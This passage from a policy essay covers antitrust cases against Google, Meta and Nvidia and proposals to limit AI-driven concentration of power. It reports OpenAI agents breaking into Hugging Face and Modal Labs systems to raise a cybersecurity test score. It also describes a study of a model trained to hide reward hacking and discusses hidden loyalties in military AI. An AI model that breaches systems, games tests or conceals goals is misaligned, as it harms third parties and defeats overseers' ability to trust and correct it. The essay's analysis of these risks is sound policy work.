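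The ruling's weak point is its reliance on a forecast. Mehta regretted having to "gaze into a crystal ball", according to Tech Policy Press' *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*. The American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, argues in its *Amicus Brief* that courts must resolve such doubts against the monopolist. It adds that Google has expanded rapidly in AI since the ruling and kept its dominance in search.

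The figures before the court supported both sides. Google estimated that ChatGPT received about 1.2 billion queries a day in March 2025 and Gemini only 140 million, so a newcomer had beaten Google in a new market despite Google's size. But nobody had taken much of the search market from Google, and the AI summaries above its search results had increased the number of searches by 1.5% to 2%.

Both sides have appealed. Google wants the appeals court to throw out the whole case, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*. MLex's *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling* (2026) reports that the department and the states accuse Mehta of rejecting the payment ban without determining whether it was necessary. The states argue that without a ban Google can "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct",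 according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. The department and Google have jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026. They are still arguing about how to carry out the existing order. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* describes Google's complaint that the authorities want more than Mehta intended.

### Google's advertising tools

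The other Google case concerns the auctions that fill advertising space on websites. A website offers its space through a program called an ad server, which passes the offer to an exchange where advertisers bid. Google owns the ad server DFP and the exchange AdX. The Justice Department sued in January 2023, and Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally tied the two together. On 2 September 2026 she declined to make Google sell either one. She called a sale "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*.

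*A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) explains that Brinkema considered a sale too complex and noted that the government had no buyer ready. Montoya objects that no serious buyer would commit before inspecting the business. Brinkema also thought AI might threaten the growth of advertising on ordinary websites, although she accepted that AI had affected this market less than it had affected search.

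Instead, Google must connect both products to competing ones, share data with competitors and stop favouring itself when it bids for advertisers, according to the Department of Justice (2026). These duties last six years, rather than the fifteen the government had asked for. Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* reports that Google has appealed.

The authorities may be partly at fault. In the interview *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?* (Hendrix, 2026), Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University says they did not gather enough engineers to challenge Google's claim that its systems were almost impossible to separate. He finds the claim odd from a company that advertises how well Gemini rewrites code. If he is right, AI could make future break-ups easier by reducing the work of splitting up shared software.

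Both judges also rejected most or all of the government's proposed rules against retaliation. Mehta considered them too vague to enforce. A phone maker that installs a competitor's chatbot is therefore protected against exclusive contracts, but it has no general protection if Google punishes it in other ways, such as by slowing its technical support. This is a serious gap for anyone worried about access denial, because a company remains fairly free to punish those who depend on it even after a court has found it to be an illegal monopolist.

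### Why the case against Meta failed

The FTC sued Meta in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, and wanted it to sell both. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025. The FTC had to prove that Meta was a monopolist at the time of the ruling. The FTC defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, which left out TikTok and YouTube. But by 2025, friends' posts took up only 17% of Americans' time on Facebook and 7% on Instagram. Users spent much of the rest watching strangers' videos selected by Meta's AI. Boasberg concluded that Meta competed with TikTok and YouTube and was not a monopolist. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

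An AI company could use the same defence. If it dominated chatbots when an authority sued but customers had moved to agents by the time of the ruling, the authority would have to prove dominance in a market that had not existed when the case began.

American agencies have now failed in all three attempts to break up a major technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

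### Nvidia and Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open AI models, for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to employees who stay. The site hosts more than 3 million models and has more than 18 million developers as users, according to *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026).

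The Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt competitors (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). By late October, the department had not made a second request, the formal demand for documents that begins a full investigation.

Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will keep working with other companies' chips and clouds. Nvidia has good reason to keep models plentiful and cheap, because more models mean more demand for chips. But it has no such reason to help models run on Google's or AMD's chips. It could make the site's software work best on its own chips, or learn from usage data which rival chip was becoming popular. Developers could move their models to another site, since anyone can copy an open-weight model, but the habits and tools of 18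 million developers would be harder to replace. The promise would protect developers better if an authority made it a binding condition of the purchase.

The European Union may not have the power to review Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. The European Commission normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million of turnover in the EU (Bologa 2026, *AI Antitrust*). Hugging Face's revenue is only about $150 million a year worldwide. Nvidia is paying about 86 times that because of what the company could become, but the EU's test is based on current sales. American merger rules depend mainly on the price, so they easily cover the purchase.

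Some member states can examine mergers below the European threshold under their own laws and refer them to the Commission. Italy did this when Nvidia bought Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software helps customers use their AI chips more efficiently. The Commission approved the purchase without conditions in December 2024, but Nvidia went to court to argue that the review should never have taken place. An EU court is due to rule on 16 December 2026. If Nvidia wins, it will be harder for the Commission to examine the Hugging Face purchase. Germany could still have a role, since its rules cover some purchases above €400 million even when the target has few sales.

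Ten civil society organisations have asked European authorities to investigate. They warn that Europe might end its dependence on foreign models but become dependent on Nvidia's chips.

The Hugging Face inquiry runs alongside a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* relays a Reuters report that officials are examining whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment. In a shortage, a cloud company that needs 10,000 chips and can get only 6,000 may buy networking equipment it does not want to get the other 4,000. Makers of competing equipment would then lose the sale even if their products were better and cheaper.

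### Partnerships and hiring instead of buying

A partnership can give a company much of what a merger would. In January 2025 FTC staff published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received a share of the developers' revenue or profits, some consultation or control rights, and commitments from the developers to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services. For example, if a cloud company invests $5 billion and the developer has to spend $4 billion of it on the investor's compute, the investor gets most of its money back as revenue, and other cloud companies cannot compete for that $4 billion.

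FTC staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to switch clouds and for other companies to get compute and skilled staff. But they did not accuse any company of breaking the law, and their study did not change the contracts. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority spent more than a year examining Microsoft and OpenAI, then decided in March 2025 that it could not review the partnership as a merger, because Microsoft influenced OpenAI but did not control it. OpenAI now also rents compute from Oracle and CoreWeave, but it gained that freedom by renegotiating with Microsoft.

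A company can also hire a start-up's staff instead of buying the start-up. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection and paid a reported $650 million, largely for a licence to its models. The British authority decided that this counted as a merger, which set a useful precedent, but approved it because Inflection had been a weak competitor. The European Commission also regarded it as a merger, but dropped the case after the EU's Court of Justice ruled in another dispute that member states could not refer mergers to the Commission if they had no power to review those mergers themselves.

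Nvidia has since made a much larger deal of this kind, agreeing to pay about $20 billion to license technology from the chip designer Groq and hiring Groq's top executives. The Justice Department is reportedly examining whether Nvidia chose this structure to avoid a merger review. If authorities allow such deals, a leading company could remove one competitor after another while each stays nominally in business.

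### Phones, messages and clouds

Other cases concern the routes by which AI reaches its users:

| Authority | Company | Concern | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Meta | Shutting rival AI assistants out of WhatsApp | Investigation opened December 2025 |
| European Commission | Google | Use of publishers' articles and YouTube videos for AI | Investigation opened December 2025 |
| European Commission | Google | Rival assistants' access to Android features and search data | Gatekeeper proceedings opened January 2026 |
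| European Commission | Amazon, Microsoft | Whether their cloud services should count as gatekeepers | Investigations opened November 2025 |
| UK Competition and Markets Authority | Google | Power in search, including its AI summaries | Designation October 2025 |
| UK Competition and Markets Authority | Apple, Google | Power over phones | Designations October 2025 |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Arm | Use of its processor designs to help its own data-centre chips | Investigation reported May 2026 |
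| China's market regulator | Nvidia | Breach of conditions on its 2020 purchase of the networking company Mellanox | Preliminary finding September 2025 |

The WhatsApp case closely resembles Tern's dispute with Acme. In October 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's business terms to exclude companies whose main product is an AI assistant, but kept its own assistant on the service. In December Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms during an investigation, and Meta let competitors keep serving users with Italian phone numbers. In February 2026 the European Commission told Meta that it also intended to impose a temporary order. The Italian order is the best evidence that an authority can act on AI within weeks. The authority could act that quickly partly because the terms were public and specified the kind of company they excluded. If Meta had secretly slowed its competitors'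 messages instead, the authority would have had to discover the slowdown before it could act.

The British designations show how quickly market boundaries can become outdated. Google's designation covers the AI summaries in its search engine but not the Gemini assistant, although people use both to answer the same questions.

The Arm investigation comes after the FTC protected Arm's independence in 2022 so that Nvidia could not use Arm's designs against other chipmakers. Arm now competes in data-centre chips itself, so it may have the same incentive.

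China's case against Nvidia looks like part of its trade dispute with the United States. The regulator announced its preliminary finding while the two governments held trade talks in Madrid. In November 2025 the White House said China had agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies as part of a truce. Whatever Nvidia did, customers cannot rely on a regulator to protect them if its government gives up cases in trade negotiations.

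### Has any of this changed who can compete?

Competition authorities have mostly taken enforcement action at the two ends of the AI stack, chips and the products through which people use AI. They have conducted studies and preliminary investigations of the cloud. None of these cases concerns TSMC, the closest thing to a quasi-monopoly today, and none accuses a frontier developer of dominating the market for models. The absence of a case against a developer is reasonable, since four developers have models of similar quality. TSMC is a harder problem because it appears to owe its position largely to better manufacturing, which competition law does not forbid.

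Few of these actions have changed who can compete. Blocking the Arm purchase kept an important supplier independent, and the Italian order kept some AI assistants on WhatsApp. The Google rulings should help AI companies get onto phones and use better search data, but any benefit is only beginning. The market was already open to AI developers before the rulings, since ChatGPT overtook Gemini while Google's exclusive contracts were still in force.

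The court cases also moved much more slowly than AI development. The search case took just over five years to reach a final judgment. When it began, OpenAI's best model was GPT-3, and ChatGPT was two years away. Open-weight models now catch up with closed ones within months, and a typical court case makes little progress in that time. Merger reviews and temporary orders came much closer to the industry's pace, so authorities that want to influence the AI market will probably have to rely on them.

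### Should authorities intervene earlier?

Sceptics' best argument is that antitrust cases are too slow. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, argues in *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* that AI disrupted Google's business faster than any judge could, and that this shows the limits of antitrust in markets that change quickly. An order based on outdated market conditions may also discourage investment. Google's economist told Mehta that if Google had to keep giving data to competitors, it would have less reason to improve its search engine. Partly for this reason, Mehta limited how much data Google must share.

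Some evidence suggests that regulation can delay products. In 2024 Apple kept its new AI features off iPhones in the EU, blaming the Digital Markets Act, and released them there about five months after their American launch. Apple dislikes the act and chose to wait, so the delay does not prove that the law prevented an earlier release.

Supporters of intervention cite cases in which authorities held back. The FTC reviewed Meta's purchase of Instagram in 2012 and let it through. When it later tried to undo the purchase, it could no longer prove that Meta had a monopoly. Google's share of American searches rose from 80% in 2009 to 89% in 2020, and the technology that threatened its position took more than a decade to arrive. According to Bologa, Gail Slater, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, warns that a dominant cloud company could favour its own AI through prices,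 bundles and better access to compute.

Both sides are partly right, because the risk of waiting depends on the layer. Models change so quickly that an order about today's best one would soon be out of date, and a dominant developer may well lose its lead before a court can act. Control of phones, messaging apps and developers' tools lasts much longer. In those markets, a mistaken order that an authority can withdraw after a year probably does less harm than an acquisition that nobody can undo.

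An economic slump could make early action more important. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that dominant companies could absorb failing competitors, as happened with railways, unless regulators act first. Merger control might not prevent these takeovers, because authorities often approve the purchase of a company that would otherwise close.

The American government may also not want to slow its leading companies. When Reuters asked about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, the Justice Department declined to discuss it but said it would "continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence". Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, so the department still has time to impose conditions before the deal closes.

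## What other limits are proposed, and do they conflict with safety?

Competition law offers little to a newspaper that loses its AI agents for criticising the supplier's founder, and nothing to citizens whose president has bought an army of obedient robots. Lawyers and AI researchers have proposed other limits, which act on different links in the chain from a technical lead to enforced rules:

| Proposal | Link it would weaken | Who could adopt it |
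|---|---|---|
| Duty to serve everyone on equal terms | From control of a service to power over its users | Legislatures, regulators |
| Data portability and interoperability | From a lead to lasting control | Legislatures, developers |
| Public compute and open-weight models | From a lead to lasting control | Governments, universities, developers |
| Public ownership stakes | From control of a service to power over its users | Governments |
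| Several suppliers of military AI | From power over users to armed force | Defence ministries |
| AI trained to obey the law | From power over users to armed force | Developers, government buyers |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | From power over users to armed force | Developers, auditors, government buyers |
| Sharing strong models with several independent bodies | From a lead to lasting control | Developers, legislatures |

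Hardly anyone has tested these ideas against the extreme version of the threat. In a September 2025 profile for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar counted a few dozen people working on that threat and one public grant programme, worth $4 million.

### Protecting customers

Railways and electricity companies have long had a legal duty to serve customers on reasonable and equal terms. *AI Neutrality* (2026), a policy blueprint from Vanderbilt University, proposes extending this duty to AI models. A developer could not unreasonably discriminate in price, speed or quality between customers in similar situations. The rule would forbid secretly giving a customer worse service as well as openly refusing to serve it. The developer's own products would count as customers, so Acme could not give its own shopping agent faster answers than it gives Tern's.

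The newspaper would no longer have to show that it competed with Acme, because it could point to similar newspapers that still had their accounts. The word "unreasonably" would let Acme keep excluding people who write malware. But a regulator would need Acme's records to tell a genuine safety rule from a pretext.

Utility regulation could also entrench the supplier it regulates. Governments often give a water company a protected monopoly because a second set of pipes would be wasteful. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) considers whether high fixed costs, learning from users and the small number of frontier developers make AI a natural monopoly too. It concludes that they do not, and the quick arrival of competitors to GPT-4 supports that view. A government that licensed a single AI utility could therefore create a monopoly that the market would not have produced.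 A neutrality rule for every large developer avoids this risk.

Portability and interoperability make it easier to leave an AI provider. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud companies to help departing customers, and it bans switching charges from January 2027. Developers have also adopted some common standards voluntarily. In 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to other software, and OpenAI adopted it the following year. But a personal agent's notes on its user may be of little use to another company's agent. If transfers are easy, someone who takes over an account could also export years of private information in minutes.

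Public compute would give customers a supplier with no profit motive, but training a frontier model on it would cost far more than governments have spent so far. Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer that opened in 2025, cost £225 million, or roughly $300 million. Anthropic has agreed to pay xAI up to fifty times that amount every year for computing capacity. Public compute could more realistically serve as a backup, running an existing open-weight model for hospitals and ministries if their supplier cuts them off. The best open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed one, so customers with a backup would lose much less if they were cut off, and the threat of a cutoff would be less effective. But the government would control the backup and could deny it to its critics.

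Governments could also buy part of an AI company. In 2025 the American government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel and a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets the president veto certain decisions. A golden share in an AI developer could let a government stop the company from cutting off service to hospitals. But a government with 10% of the shares gets a tenth of any monopoly profits, which gives it a reason to protect the monopoly. A public stake could therefore bring about the partnership between state and company that Carvalho fears. A fund that held non-voting shares and paid dividends to citizens would spread the money but would not reduce the owner's power.

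### Limiting what AI will do for its owner

Other proposals accept that someone will control very capable AI and try to limit what that person can do with it. In the 2025 article *Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents, especially those that work for governments, to refuse illegal orders. They use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that is loyal to its user but willing to break the law. They would give AI agents legal duties but not the rights of a person. A government could refuse to use any agent unless its developer had shown that the agent obeyed the law.

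Law-following AI would be most useful against a sudden coup, which is plainly illegal. It would work less well against a leader who first changes the law, fills the courts with supporters or promises pardons. An AI agent would also have to decide what the law requires when a president and a court disagree. Whoever controls the training can remove the restriction, so the proposal needs audits.

In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that score AI answers, and to hide this aim. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. This suggests that an army renting a model would have trouble finding a hidden loyalty, but inspectors inside the company might succeed. A determined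 owner with much better AI could plant a loyalty that is far harder to find.

An army could limit the damage from a hidden loyalty that auditors missed by buying its robots from several suppliers. Suppose each supplier has a 2% chance of building in such a loyalty. With one supplier, there is a 2% chance that the whole army is disloyal. With three independent suppliers that each provide a third of the robots, that chance falls below one in 100,000, but the chance that at least one supplier's robots are disloyal rises to about 6%. Forethought warns that a tenth of an automated army might be enough for a coup if the rest stood aside. Using several suppliers therefore helps only if the loyal robots would resist the disloyal ones. The suppliers must also be independent, which they are not if they all build on the same model.

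Hadshar proposes sharing the best AI widely when this is safe, and otherwise with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors. For example, if the president's advisers claimed that blocking a merger would ruin the economy, a congressional committee could check the claim with an equally capable model. That check would fail if the committee's model came from the merging company, or if the president's party controlled the committee and did not want the claim tested. Sharing a model with more bodies also gives thieves more copies to target.

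Hadshar also lists whistleblower protection, which has few drawbacks and helps against most kinds of plot. It will become less useful as AI replaces the employees who might report a plot.

### Would fewer developers be safer?

These proposals differ in how much they conflict with safety. Audits for hidden loyalties also help find AI systems with dangerous goals of their own. Open-weight models conflict most with safety, because nobody can withdraw them from any user, whether a hospital or a terrorist.

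Hadshar describes three ways concentrated power might reduce other dangers. A sole developer would feel no pressure to skimp on safety to stay ahead. If only one organisation had AI that could help design a biological weapon, fewer people could misuse it. And if one country held all the power, there could be no war between great powers.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of four competing developers has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in the next few years. The chance that at least one of them does is almost 8%. A sole developer that could take its time might have a 1% chance. But if there were also a 10% chance that its owner would use the monopoly to take over the country, the total danger would be greater than with four developers. Nobody knows the real numbers, and the comparison also leaves out that a sole developer's mistakes would affect everyone at once, with no competitor's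 model to fall back on.

Hadshar replies that the world does not have to choose between a benevolent dictatorship and a catastrophe, because regulation, international agreements and better technical methods could make competition less dangerous while leaving several developers in place. Moving to a single developer could also be the most dangerous stage, since companies and countries that expected the winner to take everything would take greater risks to avoid losing. She thinks it is unclear whether concentrating power would reduce or increase the other dangers overall.

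Attempts to prevent concentration of power can also backfire. Discussing power grabs may prompt ambitious people to attempt one, or to act before someone else does. Hadshar also warns that stronger government oversight of AI companies could make it easier for officials to seize power, even as it makes it harder for a company. For example, the American framework for early access to new models could reveal a danger in time, but it gives part of the executive branch a model up to a month before the public, the courts or the opposition can use it. Inspectors who answered to several branches of government would give any one leader less of an advantage.

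### The AI companies ask to slow down

In 2026, employees of leading AI labs asked for a departure from ordinary competition. More than 1,200 of them signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The statement asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if this ever became necessary.

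OpenAI's agents had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face and another company, Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and that companies might have to pace development to give society time to prepare.

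On 12 September, Amodei went further in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had begun to speed up AI research across the industry, and that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's might be able to take over the whole internet. He did not want to halt training. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
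2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

The heads of the other big labs agreed. Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, names Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. It took nine hours for all four labs to endorse a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that President Trump was dismissive and blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger.

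Under the first step, which needed nobody's permission, evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, and could examine how developers train their models as well as the finished product. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei proposed this mainly to prevent accidents, but auditors need the same kind of access to find a hidden loyalty.

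The second step was harder because each company has a reason to keep racing. Suppose two developers would each earn $10 billion if both slowed down and $8 billion if both raced. If only one slowed down, it would earn $3 billion and the other $15 billion. Each earns more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and earn $8 billion instead of $10 billion. A binding agreement to slow down would solve the problem. But two companies that want to raise prices have the same problem, since each is tempted to undercut the other, and competition law deliberately stops them from solving it by agreement.

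### What competitors may already agree on

Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers agreements between companies, whereas section 2 covers monopolies. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects. Lawyers call these illegal per se. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, which asks whether an agreement does more to harm competition than to help it. The likely treatment of a safety agreement depends on its content:

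| What rival developers might do together | Likely treatment in the United States |
|---|---|
| Share information about attacks and dangerous model behaviour | Usually lawful, if they leave out prices and release plans |
| Run safety tests or safety research | Rule of reason, usually lawful |
| Write a common safety standard | Rule of reason, but risky if it shuts out competitors |
| Ask Congress for a speed limit | Mostly exempt, as lobbying |
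| Agree to delay new models or limit their training | Risky, and possibly illegal per se |

Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust cases may deter even useful cooperation, including joint testing. In a June 2026 article for Lawfare, he treats a coordinated pause as the hardest case. Anthropic had said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. Each company may decide on its own to slow down or pause, but a mutual promise to do so is an agreement to hold back a product.

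A 1978 Supreme Court ruling makes such an agreement hard to defend. The National Society of Professional Engineers had barred its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be unsafe. The Court held that companies cannot justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. The argument that a race makes AI unsafe sounds similar. Developers might do better by arguing that joint safety work gives customers a more reliable product, a benefit that counts under competition law.

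European authorities are also suspicious of agreements to limit technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. The AI developers want to hold back dangerous technology, rather than safer technology as the carmakers did, but an authority may sometimes find it hard to tell the difference.

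Official guidance could remove some of the uncertainty. In another Lawfare article, Felstead suggests that the Justice Department and the FTC could commit to judging good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. ProMarket reports that in February 2026 the two agencies asked for views on new guidance for cooperation between competitors. A company can also ask the Justice Department to state, in a business review letter, whether it intends to challenge a particular plan.

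In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether a coordinated slowdown needed an exemption. According to Bologa, most panellists opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance. One warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for standards that harm competition. Another thought any rules Congress wrote would soon become obsolete, whereas agencies can easily withdraw guidance.

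### Safety or "moat-digging"?

Beyond guidance, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration called the request "moat-digging" (a moat, in business, is whatever keeps competitors out), according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Some senators had been more sympathetic and had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

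Others also doubted the companies' motives. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei asked for a slowdown while his own company was winning the race and preparing to go public. A lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of already agreeing illegally to slow down, possibly harming their subscribers, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Publicly supporting a slower pace does not by itself prove an agreement.

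Whether a slowdown would protect the leading AI companies from competition depends on which companies it binds. Suppose a follower is six months behind the leaders. If the leaders work at half speed for a year while the follower continues at full speed, the follower catches up. If the agreement also binds the follower, it stays just as far behind and now needs a year, rather than six months, to cover the same distance. A common safety standard that costs $200 million to meet would protect the leaders further, since they can easily afford it and a newcomer may not be able to.

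Amodei's essay gives the critics some support. He wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". But a plan that made the leaders give up their advantage would probably get few signatures. In August he had answered a similar accusation by saying that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies (Fortune, 2026). The companies also had a legitimate reason to ask for an exemption, because competition law does put an agreement at risk. Still, they did not need a broad exemption for most of what they proposed, and Altman said OpenAI could start on safety without one. A narrower exemption could cover only the largest training runs, expire after two years and forbid any discussion of prices.

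The White House offered self-regulation instead. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that each company would set up internal controls, work with an independent external auditor and have a board committee review the results. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and it mentions that Congress might later turn its steps into law. Amodei called the accord "a start". None of the reported terms slows development, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums them up as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

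The accord is weak as a limit on power because a board committee can restrain a chief executive only if he does not control the board. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes and can replace directors who displease him. The auditors might be more independent, but less so if the company chooses and pays them. The accord could still be useful if auditors published their findings, since customers and legislators would learn things that only the companies now know.

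By November, Amodei was asking for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes a law that would require developers to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also control the pace of frontier development and set a speed limit to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", the feedback loop behind a possible intelligence explosion. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators.

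A speed limit set by law would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not making an agreement with one another. It could also reduce the concentration of power, because the feedback loop it would limit is the main cause of extreme dominance in Sytsma's model. The same limit would address the danger of losing control of AI, which is the best reason to think that safety and competition do not always conflict.

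But officials would need to inspect every leading lab to enforce a speed limit on AI development, and a president could overlook violations by a company he favoured. That company might then pull ahead while the law held back its competitors. Congress could make such favouritism harder by requiring inspectors to send their reports to the opposition and the courts as well as to the president's officials.
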